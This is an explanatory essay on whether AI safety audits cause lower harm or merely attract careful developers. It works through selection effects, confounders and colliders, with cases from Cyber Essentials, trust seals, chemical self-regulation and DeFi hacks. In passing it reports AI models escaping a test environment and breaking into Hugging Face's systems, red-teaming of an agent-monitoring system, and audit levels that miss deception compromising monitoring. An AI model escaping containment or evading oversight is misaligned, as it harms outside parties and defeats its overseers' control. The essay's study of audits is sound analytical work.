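# Do Safety Audits Reduce Harm, or Do Careful Developers Audit More?

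## What it means for a safety audit to reduce harm

A safety audit is a structured check, usually by an outsider, of whether a product or the company that makes it meets safety claims or standards. Onsite checks of this sort are common in nuclear power, banking, meat production and drug manufacturing, as Charnock, Williams and colleagues note in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026). AI companies have recently begun to accept them too. In early December 2026, the White House published commitments by six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) to hire an external auditor by the end of the month. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported that the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for finishing the audits.

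Suppose that in a few years, audited AI models have caused fewer incidents than unaudited ones. The audits may have prevented some incidents by finding faults that developers then repaired. But a developer that volunteers for an audit is probably careful in other ways too, and its models might have caused few incidents even without one. Both explanations fit the same result, and someone deciding whether to pay for audits, or to require them by law, needs to know how much of the difference is due to each.

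### Audits, evaluations and who carries them out

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines evaluation, verification and auditing for the most capable ("frontier") AI. An evaluation is any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a model, a system or the organisation that runs it. Verification means confirming whether a specific claim is true, such as a claim about how much computing power a developer used for training. A frontier AI audit includes both. Outsiders with deep access to non-public information verify the developer's claims about safety and security, and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards.

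A pre-deployment evaluation is a narrower exercise in which the developer or an outsider tests an AI model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before release. Every major AI laboratory now publishes such evaluations before deploying a new model, according to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026). Frontier developers therefore differ less in whether their models are tested than in who tests them and how thoroughly.

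*FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, places evaluators on a spectrum from first-party (the developer's own staff) through second-party (contractors) to third-party (independent). Real cases can be hard to place, such as the nonprofit METR's (2026) test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. OpenAI let METR send prompts to the finished model and a "railfree" version through an API, the interface that software uses to reach a model, and showed METR the model's raw written reasoning. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. METR disclosed these terms and called the evaluation independent. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter test that is hard to reconcile with a developer's right to approve the write-up, because it requires that independent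 evaluators be able to communicate their findings without undue influence from the developer.

### Why "audited" is not one treatment

Brundage and colleagues sort audits of frontier developers into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) based on how confident an auditor can be in the conclusion.

| Level | Time and access | What auditors can detect | What they can miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; API access to several versions of one system, a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documentation | Abilities that take skill to draw out; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
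| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; partial access to model internals, safety documents, staff interviews | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems outside the sampled areas; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Most concealment and corner-cutting; undisclosed major training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself; tampered hardware supply chains |
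| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several audit teams, unannounced inspections, checks on the hardware | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new evasion techniques; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit costs $1 million or more, and audits at the two highest levels cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 achievable, AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible.

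Even the two lowest levels differ widely. An AAL-1 auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value, and might conclude that three weeks of API access turned up no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. An AAL-2 auditor might reproduce the company's own tests and confirm that the company followed its release procedure. Both audits would get the same value in a dataset that records only whether an audit took place.

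Audits also differ in what they examine and when. Apollo Research's *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* distinguishes five categories: evaluations of the AI system, security audits, deployment audits, audits of training design and audits of governance. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. In 2026, OpenAI's internal models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that pre-release tests of the final model could not have caught this problem, which arose much earlier in development.

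One response is the embedded assessment, in which evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Charnock and colleagues describe two early ones. In March 2026 a single METR staff member spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. That summer METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, spent six days onsite at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident, but could not query the model involved. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors, including Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that its staff have six weeks to review OpenAI's internal tests for behaviours such as deception. OpenAI's chief executive had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI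 announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive. These assessments don't fit neatly on the AAL scale, because evaluators see live internal systems, which goes beyond AAL-1, but only for days or weeks, while AAL-2 takes months.

The variety of audits matters because a causal effect needs a cause with one well-defined meaning. *Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes*, a paper on medical statistics, describes the problem as "comparing different treatments under the same label". If a study finds that audited models cause fewer incidents, that finding applies to the mix of audits those developers had. If most were three-week API tests, the finding is weak evidence about multiyear audits with full access.

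### What people use audits for

Some audits improve the product. Brundage and colleagues cite testing by the British and American government AI institutes, which found safety issues that developers addressed before release. An audit can also stop or delay a release. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023) gives this as a main hope for evaluations, which would identify systems with dangerous abilities or the wrong goals and so help keep them out of situations where they could do damage. Buyers, insurers, investors or regulators may also want an audit to help them understand the product.

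Repairing a product or holding it back prevents harm directly, while informing people through a report reduces harm only if somebody acts on it, such as a customer who picks another supplier or a regulator who orders a change. Information can also increase total harm. Brundage and colleagues expect credible audits to encourage wider adoption of AI, and a product with half the risk per user but three times as many users will cause more incidents than before.

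An accurate audit does not necessarily reduce harm. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* deals with accuracy, specifically which claims about a model a clean result supports, given a harm rate and a number of test prompts. But an evaluator could measure a model's dangers perfectly and still prevent no harm if the developer releases the model unchanged. An audit can also make a product safer without finding anything wrong, because a developer that expects an auditor may strengthen its safeguards beforehand.

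Developers also hold models back with no auditor involved. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused access to a new model after limited internal use exposed kinds of failure that its pre-deployment evaluations had missed. An audit deserves credit only for outcomes that would not have happened without it, so an outside audit of the same model that month would have deserved none for the pause.

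### Two outcomes for every product

Statisticians make that "otherwise" precise by giving each product two potential outcomes. Y₁ is the harm the product causes if it is audited, and Y₀ is the harm it causes if it is not. In the simplest case, each is 1 if there is an incident and 0 if there is not. The effect of the audit on that product is Y₁ − Y₀, which is negative when the audit prevents harm. We can observe only one of the two outcomes for each product. If the product was audited, we observe Y₁, and Y₀ is counterfactual.

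Averages get further. Write A=1 for audited products and A=0 for unaudited ones, E for an average, and a vertical bar for "among". Anyone with data on both groups can compute the observed difference:

E[Y₁ | A=1] − E[Y₀ | A=0]

Now subtract and add back the quantity that no dataset contains, E[Y₀ | A=1], the average harm that the audited products would have caused without their audits. The observed difference becomes:

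E[Y₁ − Y₀ | A=1] + (E[Y₀ | A=1] − E[Y₀ | A=0])

The observed difference in harm between audited and unaudited products equals the effect on the audited plus the selection effect. The effect on the audited is the average change in harm that audits cause among products that had them. The selection effect is the difference in harm that would exist between the two groups even if audits did nothing.

Peng Ding's textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) gives the same decomposition and calls the observed difference the "prima facie" causal effect. The identity is algebraic and holds for any data. The difficulty is the missing quantity, which more data of the same kind does not supply. With records on a million products, we could estimate the observed difference very precisely and still not know how much of it is due to the audits and how much to selection. Ding adds that without random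 assignment the selection effect can be arbitrarily large, especially where the outcome has no upper limit, as with money lost. The selection effect can also run in the other direction. If a regulator sends auditors mainly to the worst offenders, the audited group starts out more dangerous, and audits that work well can look useless or harmful.

The notation works only if one developer's audit doesn't change how much harm other developers cause, which may not be true for AI. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors who work with several companies to pass on good practices. If some of those practices reach unaudited companies, the observed difference between audited and unaudited companies shrinks even though the audits reduce harm.

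### Two hundred developers

In a hypothetical group of 200 developers with one model each, 100 are careful and 100 are careless. Each careful developer has a 5% risk of an incident over some period, and 80 of them have an audit. Each careless developer has a 25% risk, and 20 of them have an audit. The table gives the expected number of incidents, first if audits have no effect, then if they halve the risk for careless developers but don't change it for careful ones.

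| Group | Developers | Incidents if audits do nothing | Incidents if audits halve careless developers' risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Careful, audited | 80 | 4 | 4 |
| Careless, audited | 20 | 5 | 2.5 |
| All audited | 100 | 9 | 6.5 |
| Careful, unaudited | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| Careless, unaudited | 80 | 20 | 20 |
| All unaudited | 100 | 21 | 21 |

When audits have no effect, 9% of audited developers have an incident, compared with 21% of unaudited developers. Selection accounts for the entire apparent reduction of 57%, because careful developers make up four-fifths of the audited group but one-fifth of the unaudited group.

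If audits do halve the careless developers' risk, the audited group's incident rate drops to 6.5% and the gap widens to 14.5 points. Audits account for 2.5 of those points (9 minus 6.5), and the other 12 (21 minus 9) are the same selection effect as before. Someone who knew only the two rates would conclude that audits cut incidents by 69%, when they cut the audited group's incidents by 28%.

An analyst also cannot tell from the two rates alone whether the audits reduced harm. The rates would still be 6.5% and 21% if the audits had no effect and 7.5% of the audited developers were careless, instead of the 20% in the table. To tell these cases apart, the analyst has to know something about how careful the developers were before the audits, or find audits that went to developers for reasons unrelated to their carefulness.

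### Three questions with different answers

"Do audits reduce harm?" can mean at least three things, and even in this small example the answers come apart.

The effect on the audited is the average effect of the audits that now take place. In the example, these audits prevent 2.5 incidents per hundred, a low figure because most go to careful developers, who gain nothing from them.

A legislator is more likely to ask whether a mandate would help the developers who now avoid audits. Those hundred developers have 21 expected incidents, 20 of them at careless firms. Halving the careless firms' risk would prevent 10 incidents, four times as many as the voluntary audits prevent. *A First Course in Causal Inference* uses separate symbols for the average effect on the treated, on the untreated and on everybody. In the example, these effects are 2.5, 10 and 6.25 points, all smaller than the observed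 gap of 14.5 points.

The estimate for a mandate also assumes that an audit works equally well on a developer who did not want it. *Extending the sufficient component cause model* (2012), a paper on causal reasoning in epidemiology, states the general condition that an exposure must have the same effect on an individual regardless of how the exposure came about. This may not hold for audits. A careless developer under compulsion may buy the cheapest audit that satisfies the law and ignore the findings. But Apollo Research argued in 2023 that auditors' recommendations need regulatory authority behind them to improve safety. If so, a compulsory audit might achieve more than a voluntary one. The effect also depends on what kind of audit the law requires. Charnock and colleagues quote an Illinois statute, SB 315, that requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit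 their compliance with the statute, while the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has signatories bring in qualified outside evaluators to test the models themselves.

Comparing audited with unaudited products can't show whether a deeper audit would help more, for example AAL-2 instead of AAL-1, because developers audited at either level count as audited. In the earlier example, 20 careless developers had audits. If ten of those audits were thorough and eliminated the developer's risk, while the other ten were superficial and did nothing, the 20 developers' expected incidents would still fall from 5 to 2.5, and the audited group's rate would still be 6.5%. But replacing the ten superficial audits with thorough ones would prevent another 2.5 incidents, while a law requiring superficial audits for every unaudited developer in the example would prevent none.

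## Why audited developers differ from unaudited ones

The selection effect has run in both directions in certification schemes outside AI. Some schemes attract mainly careful organisations, and others attract risky ones.

### Careful organisations and the Cyber Essentials certificate

Cyber Essentials is a certificate that the British government launched in 2014. It covers five basic protections against common internet attacks: firewalls, secure configuration, control of user accounts, malware protection and prompt software updates. For the standard certificate, an organisation assesses itself and a certification body reviews its answers. Cyber Essentials Plus adds independent testing of the organisation's systems, so it comes closer to a real audit.

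The UK government announced in February 2026, in *Businesses urged to “lock the door” on cyber criminals*, that organisations with the Cyber Essentials certificate had made 92% fewer insurance claims "last year", "proving it works". The government did not specify a comparison group. The figure is older than "last year" implies, because the cyber security minister, Feryal Clark, had already used it in *Cyber Essentials 10 years on* in October 2024. In November 2024, Anne W, an official at the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), attributed it in *A decade of Cyber Essentials* to the provider of the free insurance that comes with certification. Neither Clark nor Anne W gave the year of the claims or mentioned whether the uncertified organisations had the same policy.

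The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) commissioned the *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024) from the research firm Pye Tait. The evaluation cites an earlier, more specific NCSC finding, based on claims in 2022, that certified policyholders made 80% fewer claims than uncertified holders of the same policy. The NCSC (2022) had put the reduction at 60% for small and medium-sized firms. The rise from 60% to 92% could reflect better protection or just a different comparison.

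Certified and uncertified policyholders might differ even if their policies were identical. A certified organisation gets £25,000 of cover at no extra cost if it is based in the UK, has a turnover below £20 million and opts in. An uncertified organisation has to buy its cover, and those that expect to need it have the most reason to buy. Kanishka Narayan (2025), a junior minister, told Parliament that the government holds no data on whether certified organisations reported incidents, so it can't check the insurance figure against its own records.

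Certified organisations are unusual in other ways. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* (2024) reports that fewer than 1% of eligible organisations are certified. According to the DSIT evaluation, 0.2% of businesses with fewer than ten staff have a certificate, compared with 31% of those with 250 or more. Pye Tait surveyed 606 current and former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never been certified. In the first group, 47% used another security standard or scheme, compared with 28% in the second. Pye Tait weighted the second group to resemble the first in size and location, but did no closer matching. Certification bodies passed the survey on to their own customers, and only 6% of the uncertified organisations that Pye Tait telephoned took part.

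In the survey, certificate holders also rated how far they would have adopted each of the five protections without certification, from 1 (not at all) to 10 (fully). The average ratings ranged from 8.4 to 9.2. If these ratings are accurate, certification changed little for these organisations, so Y₁ and Y₀ were nearly the same and most of the 92% is due to selection.

But people may overestimate what they would have done unprompted, as DSIT acknowledges. One large company told the interviewers that certification had drawn its attention to 500 to 600 machines near the end of their life, which nobody would otherwise have been watching. About 40% of sole traders and small organisations told the NCSC (2024) that they were putting the protections in place for the first time.

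### What the technical evidence adds

There is good evidence that the protections themselves work. In a 2015 study cited by DSIT, Such and colleagues examined 200 vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit over the internet. The five protections mitigated 99% of them, and none were mitigated without the protections. In a 2019 study of 20 small and medium-sized firms, the same group found 137 vulnerabilities that applied to at least one firm. The protections fully mitigated 69% of these and partly mitigated another 29%.

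These results show that the protections work, not that the certificate does. A firm with all five protections is just as hard to break into without a certificate. In a 2023 government survey that DSIT cites, 20% of businesses reported having all five, many times the share with a certificate.

The better the protections work, the more easily selection can explain the insurance figure. A 92% reduction means that uncertified organisations claim 12.5 times as often as certified ones (1 ÷ 0.08). If certification had no effect and organisations were either careful or careless, careless ones would have to claim at least 12.5 times as often as careful ones to produce this gap, and more than that unless every certified organisation were careful and every uncertified one careless. A ratio that large would be hard to believe for most kinds of carefulness, but it is quite possible if "careful" means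 having protections that stop nearly all common attacks. The 99% result therefore doesn't show how much of the reduction certification caused, because that depends on how many organisations adopted the protections in order to be certified.

Some organisations certify for reasons that have little to do with how careful they are. In the DSIT survey, 35% of respondents gave a requirement in government contracts as their single main reason for first getting certified. Other figures are lower. The NCSC reported in 2024 that 13% of organisations named a government contract and another 13% a commercial one. CyberSmart, which sells certification, reported that about 29% of certificates in the year to June 2026 were required by someone else. The surveys asked different questions, and a firm that first certified to win a contract may later renew for other reasons.

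When audits are required, less careful firms get audited too, although firms that bid for government work still differ from other firms. The wealth management company St James's Place required more than 2,800 partner businesses to get Cyber Essentials Plus, and the NCSC reports that security incidents then fell by about 80%. This is better evidence than comparing volunteers with everyone else, because the partners didn't choose to be audited. But there was no comparison group of partners without the requirement, and the company may have tightened security in other ways at the same time.

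### Risky websites and trust seals

In the 2000s, many websites displayed seals from "trust authorities", organisations that certified a site's privacy practices for a fee. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, checked whether the certified sites deserved trust, using data on about half a million popular sites from a company called SiteAdvisor. SiteAdvisor's software gave each web form a new email address and counted the messages that arrived. It also installed the programs that sites offered and scanned for spyware. (Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.)

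| Group | Sites | Untrustworthy | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Certified by TRUSTe | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Not certified by TRUSTe | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| Certified by BBBOnLine (privacy seal) | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |

Sites with a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known certifier, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. The difference remained when Edelman controlled for traffic and type of site, and when he compared only sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests.

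Edelman explains the pattern as adverse selection, in which the worst candidates are the most eager to take part. A dubious site gains a lot from looking safe, and if the certifier relies mostly on what applicants report about themselves, a dubious site can get the seal as easily as an honest one. TRUSTe had revoked two certificates in ten years, and it had not required a member to change anything in response to any of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003. BBBOnLine examined applicants in more detail, and its members were slightly more trustworthy than average. With only 287 sites, however, the difference was not statistically significant.

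TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of the study, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site first had to change its policies, practices or website. Both claims could be true without contradicting Edelman's numbers. Suppose 8% of TRUSTe's members would have been untrustworthy without the seal, and the required changes reduced this to 5.4%. Certification would then have prevented about a third of the bad behaviour among members, but shoppers would still have been right to treat the seal as a bad sign. It is doubtful that the changes reduced the behaviour SiteAdvisor measured, because TRUSTe's rules restricted neither the number of emails a site sent nor the advertising software it bundled with downloads.

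Risky organisations can also want an audit for honest reasons, because they have more to lose. In decentralised finance, where software handles loans and trades without a bank, riskier projects are more likely to buy audits. An observer who knows only that audited organisations are riskier can't tell whether they wanted to reduce their risk or to appear safer than they were.

### Responsible Care and the choice of outcome

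Responsible Care is a self-regulation programme that the American chemical industry adopted in 1988, four years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The industry's main trade association made participation a condition of membership. Companies promised to follow codes on matters such as pollution prevention and process safety, but until the 2000s no outsider had to certify that they did. The early programme is therefore better evidence about who joins such schemes, and what promises achieve, than about outside audits.

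King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, followed about 3,600 chemical facilities from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each facility's emissions by toxicity and compared them with the level expected for its size and industry. Dirtier companies were more likely to join the industry's self-regulation program, and members improved more slowly than non-members.

Differences between the companies could still explain a slower improvement. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to remove these differences with an instrument, which is something that affects a company's pollution only by changing its chance of joining. Using data on about 3,300 plants from 1988 to 2001, they estimated that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% relative to comparable plants outside the programme. They used a similar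 method in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013) and estimated that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69%.

One likely reason for the opposite results is that accidents and emissions harm different people. An explosion can kill a company's own workers and shut its plant, while routine emissions mostly harm the neighbours. A company that joins and then follows only the codes that serve its own interests would have fewer accidents without polluting less. The results also count against the idea that members were simply more careful companies, since more careful companies should have had both fewer accidents and lower emissions.

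AI audits could have a similarly uneven effect. A developer has more reason of its own to repair a flaw that would let a competitor steal its model than one that helps users defraud strangers. A study that measures only thefts might find a large benefit from audits, while one that measures only fraud might find none.

### What differs between AI developers

A confounder affects both the chance of being audited and the chance of harm. Audits look better than they are if the confounder makes audits more likely and harm less likely, and worse than they are if it makes both more likely. The table gives the likely direction of the bias for eight confounders, with harm measured by the number of incidents per model.

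| Confounder | Link to audits | Link to harm | Audits look |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety culture | Careful developers invite outsiders in | Careful developers leave fewer faults | Better |
| Money and staff | Rich developers can afford audits | They can also afford to fix faults | Better |
| Model capability | Auditors concentrate on the most capable models | Capable models can do more damage | Worse |
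| Number of users | Popular models attract more scrutiny | More use gives more chances for incidents | Worse |
| Open or closed weights | Closed models need the developer's permission for deep tests | Users can strip safeguards from open models | Unclear |
| Release schedule | A rushed developer has less time for an audit | Rushed work leaves more faults | Better |
| Legal exposure | Fear of lawsuits and legal duties lead to audits | Fear of lawsuits encourages care, but duties often target powerful models | Unclear |
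| Earlier incidents | An incident can prompt an audit | A developer with one incident may be prone to more | Worse |

Safety culture is probably the hardest of these to measure. Published safety policies and pre-deployment evaluations are weak evidence of it, because every major laboratory has them. Better signs might be how often a developer has delayed a launch over a safety concern, or how quickly it fixes faults that outsiders report, but companies rarely publish either.

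Money is easier to measure, but its effect is more complicated than the table suggests. Audits are expensive, so a small, careful company may not be able to afford one. A rich company can hire more safety engineers, but it can also train a more powerful model and advertise it to more people. If an analyst compares models of similar capability and popularity, money's remaining effect should mostly make audits look more effective.

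Auditors focus mostly on the best-known developers, whose models tend to be the most capable and the most widely used. Comparing all audited models with all unaudited ones would therefore largely compare frontier models with smaller ones. A small model with few users may have no recorded incidents even if its developer was careless.

A model has open weights if the developer publishes the numbers that the model learned in training, so that anyone can download and run it. Outsiders can then test the model without the developer's permission, which makes some kinds of evaluation more common, but an audit of internal practices still needs the developer's cooperation. Users can remove the safeguards from an open model, and the developer can't withdraw it after a problem appears, but harm from a privately run copy is harder to trace to the model. Open weights can therefore bias a comparison of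 audited and unaudited developers in either direction, depending on how the study defines an audit and how much of the harm it detects.

Pressure to release quickly can change from month to month within one company. A developer that normally welcomes auditors may skip an audit when a competitor is about to launch, and its engineers may skip other checks in the same week. Comparing a company's audited models with its own unaudited ones therefore controls for lasting differences in culture and money between companies, but not for changes in release pressure.

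Legal exposure can bias a comparison of audited and unaudited developers in either direction. Fear of lawsuits gives a developer a reason both to hire an auditor and to be careful, which makes audits look more effective. But laws that require audits, such as the Illinois law on large frontier developers, often cover only developers whose models could do the most harm, which makes audits look less effective.

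Earlier incidents can make audits look either less or more effective than they are. In a dataset comparing developers, METR and Redwood Research's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in would appear next to a serious incident that it did not cause and could not have prevented, which would count against audits. Comparing the same developer before and after an audit instead overstates the benefit, because developers tend to call in auditors after an unusually bad period, which is likely to give way to a more ordinary one with or without an audit.

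These biases may partly cancel out, so adjusting for only some of them could produce an estimate further from the truth than the raw comparison. Capability and number of users, which make audits look worse, are fairly easy to measure, but safety culture, which makes audits look better, is hard to measure. An analyst who adjusts only for capability and number of users would remove the downward biases but leave the upward one.

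### What to control for, and what to leave alone

A causal diagram is a drawing with an arrow from each cause to each of its effects. A simple one for audits has four variables: the developer's carefulness, the audit, the model's safeguards at release, and harm. Arrows go from carefulness to the other three, from the audit to safeguards, and from safeguards to harm.

The diagram connects audits with harm in three ways:

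- audit → safeguards → harm
- audit ← carefulness → harm
- audit ← carefulness → safeguards → harm

Only the first path represents an effect of the audit. The other two exist because careful developers are more likely to have audits and less likely to cause harm. Comparing equally careful developers blocks those two paths and leaves the first open. The other confounders also affect both the audit and harm, so a fuller diagram would treat them the same way.

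Comparing only models with equally good safeguards is also a mistake, because safeguards at release are partly a result of the audit. Suppose a lottery assigns audits to half of 200 developers, so selection plays no role. Careful developers install strong safeguards with or without an audit, while careless ones do so only if an auditor makes them.

| Group | Developers | Safeguards at release | Risk of an incident | Expected incidents |
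| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Careful, audited | 50 | Strong | 5% | 2.5 |
| Careless, audited | 50 | Strong | 10% | 5 |
| Careful, unaudited | 50 | Strong | 5% | 2.5 |
| Careless, unaudited | 50 | Weak | 20% | 10 |

Audited developers have 7.5 expected incidents per hundred and unaudited ones have 12.5, so audits prevent 5, or two-fifths. Among developers with strong safeguards, the audited rate is still 7.5 per hundred, but the unaudited rate is only 5, because this comparison excludes the 50 careless unaudited developers. Audits therefore appear to increase incidents by half.

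Holding safeguards fixed removes the audit's benefit from the comparison, since the audit helped only by improving safeguards. It also makes the groups unequal in carefulness, although the lottery had made them equal. An unaudited developer with strong safeguards must be careful, while an audited one may have installed them only because of the auditor. Statisticians call safeguards a collider here because both the audit and carefulness affect them. Holding a collider fixed creates an association between its causes even if they were previously unrelated.

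Whether a variable is safe to control for often depends on when it is measured. The number of users before an audit is a confounder, but a good audit report may attract new users, so the number afterwards is partly an effect of the audit. Analysts can safely control for a developer's safeguards if they measure them before the developer learns of the audit and starts to prepare.

The Cyber Essentials survey shows how hard it is to separate prior carefulness from a certificate's effect using data from a single date. Among certificate holders, 26% also met ISO 27001, an international standard for information security, compared with 11% of organisations that had never been certified. The gap may reflect prior carefulness, but some organisations may have got ISO 27001 because of Cyber Essentials, since DSIT lists it among the further steps that organisations took beyond the five protections. Controlling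 for ISO 27001 would hide part of the effect of Cyber Essentials on those organisations, while leaving it out would attribute to Cyber Essentials security that other organisations already had. An analyst can't separate the two groups without knowing when each organisation got its two certificates.

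## How incident counts mislead

A comparison of equally careful developers can still be wrong if the analyst miscounts their incidents. These mistakes are easiest to see in decentralised finance (DeFi), the source of many popular statistics about audits. DeFi services, such as loans and trades, run on programs called smart contracts. These programs sit on a blockchain, a shared public ledger that no single company controls. Customers deposit money into the programs, and an attacker can take it if the code has a flaw. Victims rarely get their money back because nobody can reverse a blockchain transaction.

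DeFi attracts researchers because the thefts and many of the audits are public. An auditor typically spends weeks checking a project's code before launch, gives the developer a list of faults to fix, and checks the repairs before issuing a final report. For *Auditing Smart Contracts* (2025), Landsman, Lyandres and colleagues collected nearly 10,000 audit reports on thousands of projects and records of more than 300 hacks.

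The press and the audit firms also publish simpler statistics. Flanagan reported in DL News (*This firm studied DeFi hacks and found riskier protocols share one trait*) that projects without a published audit had a 68% greater chance of hacks and other failures. The figure came from research that Exponential, a startup that rates DeFi risks, did with DL News's sister company.

### Missing denominators

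Halborn, a company that sells audits, examined the 100 largest DeFi hacks from 2014 to 2024 and reported that only 20% of the hacked projects had an audit. Whether this suggests that audits help depends on how common they are. If 20% of all projects had one, the hacked projects would be typical, and there would be no sign that audits made a difference. The figure lacks a denominator, the number of audited and unaudited projects at risk, including those never hacked.

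The relative risk is the audited projects' risk of a hack divided by the unaudited projects' risk. Suppose there are N projects, of which a share p have an audit, and H hacked projects, of which a share h have an audit. The audited projects' risk is hH/(pN), and the unaudited projects' risk is (1 − h)H/((1 − p)N). When we divide one by the other, H and N cancel:

relative risk = [h/(1 − h)] ÷ [p/(1 − p)]

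This ratio is the odds of having an audit among hacked projects divided by the odds among all projects. Epidemiologists use the same formula, which they call the screening method, to monitor vaccines. *Real-Time Monitoring of the Effectiveness of Six COVID-19 Vaccines against Laboratory-Confirmed COVID-19* derives it from infection rates and applies it in Hungary, and *Application of the screening method for estimating COVID-19 vaccine effectiveness* does the same kind of analysis for Germany. In both countries, researchers knew what share of infected people and what share of the whole population had been vaccinated.

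In Halborn's list, h is 20%, so the odds are 0.25. Landsman and colleagues put the audit rate among all projects at 42%, which gives odds of 0.72 and a relative risk of 0.35. Audited projects would then be about a third as likely as unaudited ones to be hacked. But if only 10% of all projects had audits, the relative risk would be 2.25, and audited projects would be more than twice as likely to be hacked.

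The 42% also doesn't match Halborn's list well. It describes projects launched since 2020, when there were only a handful of auditors, while the list goes back to 2014. Some of the older victims could hardly have found an auditor, so including them makes audits look more protective than they were.

Some of the other 80% of victims may also have had an audit. An earlier edition, Halborn's *Top 100 DeFi Hacks*, covers 2016 to 2023 and classes 20% of the hacked projects as audited but only 39% as unaudited. Halborn's *Breaking Down the Top 50 DeFi Hacks* explains a similar gap. Halborn marked the audit question "not applicable" for 38% of those hacks because the smart contract played no significant role, for example when a thief stole a private key, which works like a password. If we count only the 20 audited and 39 unaudited projects in the *Top 100*, the relative risk at a 42% audit rate rises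 from 0.35 to 0.71.

Other lists contain many more audited victims. *The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security* (Beyer, 2026) counted 218 hacks between January 2022 and March 2026, 105 of them on projects with at least one public audit. *The ack3 H1 2026 DeFi Incident Dataset* (Gattermayer, Kalivoda and Bašović, 2026) found an earlier audit in 68 incidents from the first half of 2026 and none in 35.

A list of projects is a safer starting point than a list of hacks. In *SoK: Decentralized Finance (DeFi) Attacks*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2022) took 776 projects from DefiLlama, a public database, and found that 563 (73%) had audits. Attackers had hit 23 of the audited projects (4.1%) and 33 of the 213 unaudited ones (15.5%). Zhou and colleagues interpreted this difference as a fourfold reduction in risk.

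The table applies the formula to each list of hacks, using three possible audit rates for all projects. A figure below 1 favours audits.

| List of hacks | Audited and other victims | Relative risk if 10% of all projects had audits | If 42% did | If 73% did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Halborn, 2014–2024 | 20 and 80 | 2.25 | 0.35 | 0.09 |
| Halborn, 2016–2023, known status only | 20 and 39 | 4.6 | 0.71 | 0.19 |
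| Beyer | 105 and 113 | 8.4 | 1.3 | 0.35 |
| Gattermayer and colleagues, known status only | 68 and 35 | 17 | 2.7 | 0.74 |

At the same 42% audit rate, audits appear to cut risk by 65% in one list and nearly triple it in another. Part of the reason may be how thoroughly the researchers searched for audits. Gattermayer and colleagues searched project and auditor archives for reports on the hacked projects. A less thorough search for audits of unhacked projects would miss some, which would make p too low and audits look harmful.

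Incident counts that omit the number of projects at risk can therefore make audits look more or less effective than they are. Fixing this requires a register of all projects at risk, with audit status collected in the same way for hacked and unhacked ones.

AI incident counts have the same problem. In *The Watchtower Imperative*, Williams and Scurrell (2026) cite 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, and take the increase as a sign that deployment is outpacing safety assurance. But people also used AI much more in 2025 than in 2023. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) finds that an index of incidents has declined relative to usage.

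Comparisons between developers need usage figures too. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) links OpenAI to more incidents than any company that files with the US securities regulator, except Google's parent, Alphabet. OpenAI has also had more outside evaluations than most developers and has a very large number of users. If developers with outside audits accounted for 80% of recorded incidents and 95% of AI use, their rate of recorded incidents per use would be 0.21 times that of other developers. If they accounted for the same share of incidents but only half of AI use, their rate would be 4 times that of other developers.

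Public databases can't supply these usage figures. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), for example, samples public disclosures, not deployed systems or the tasks AI agents carry out. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends getting denominators from the organisations that deploy AI, which know how often they use it.

### Audit scope

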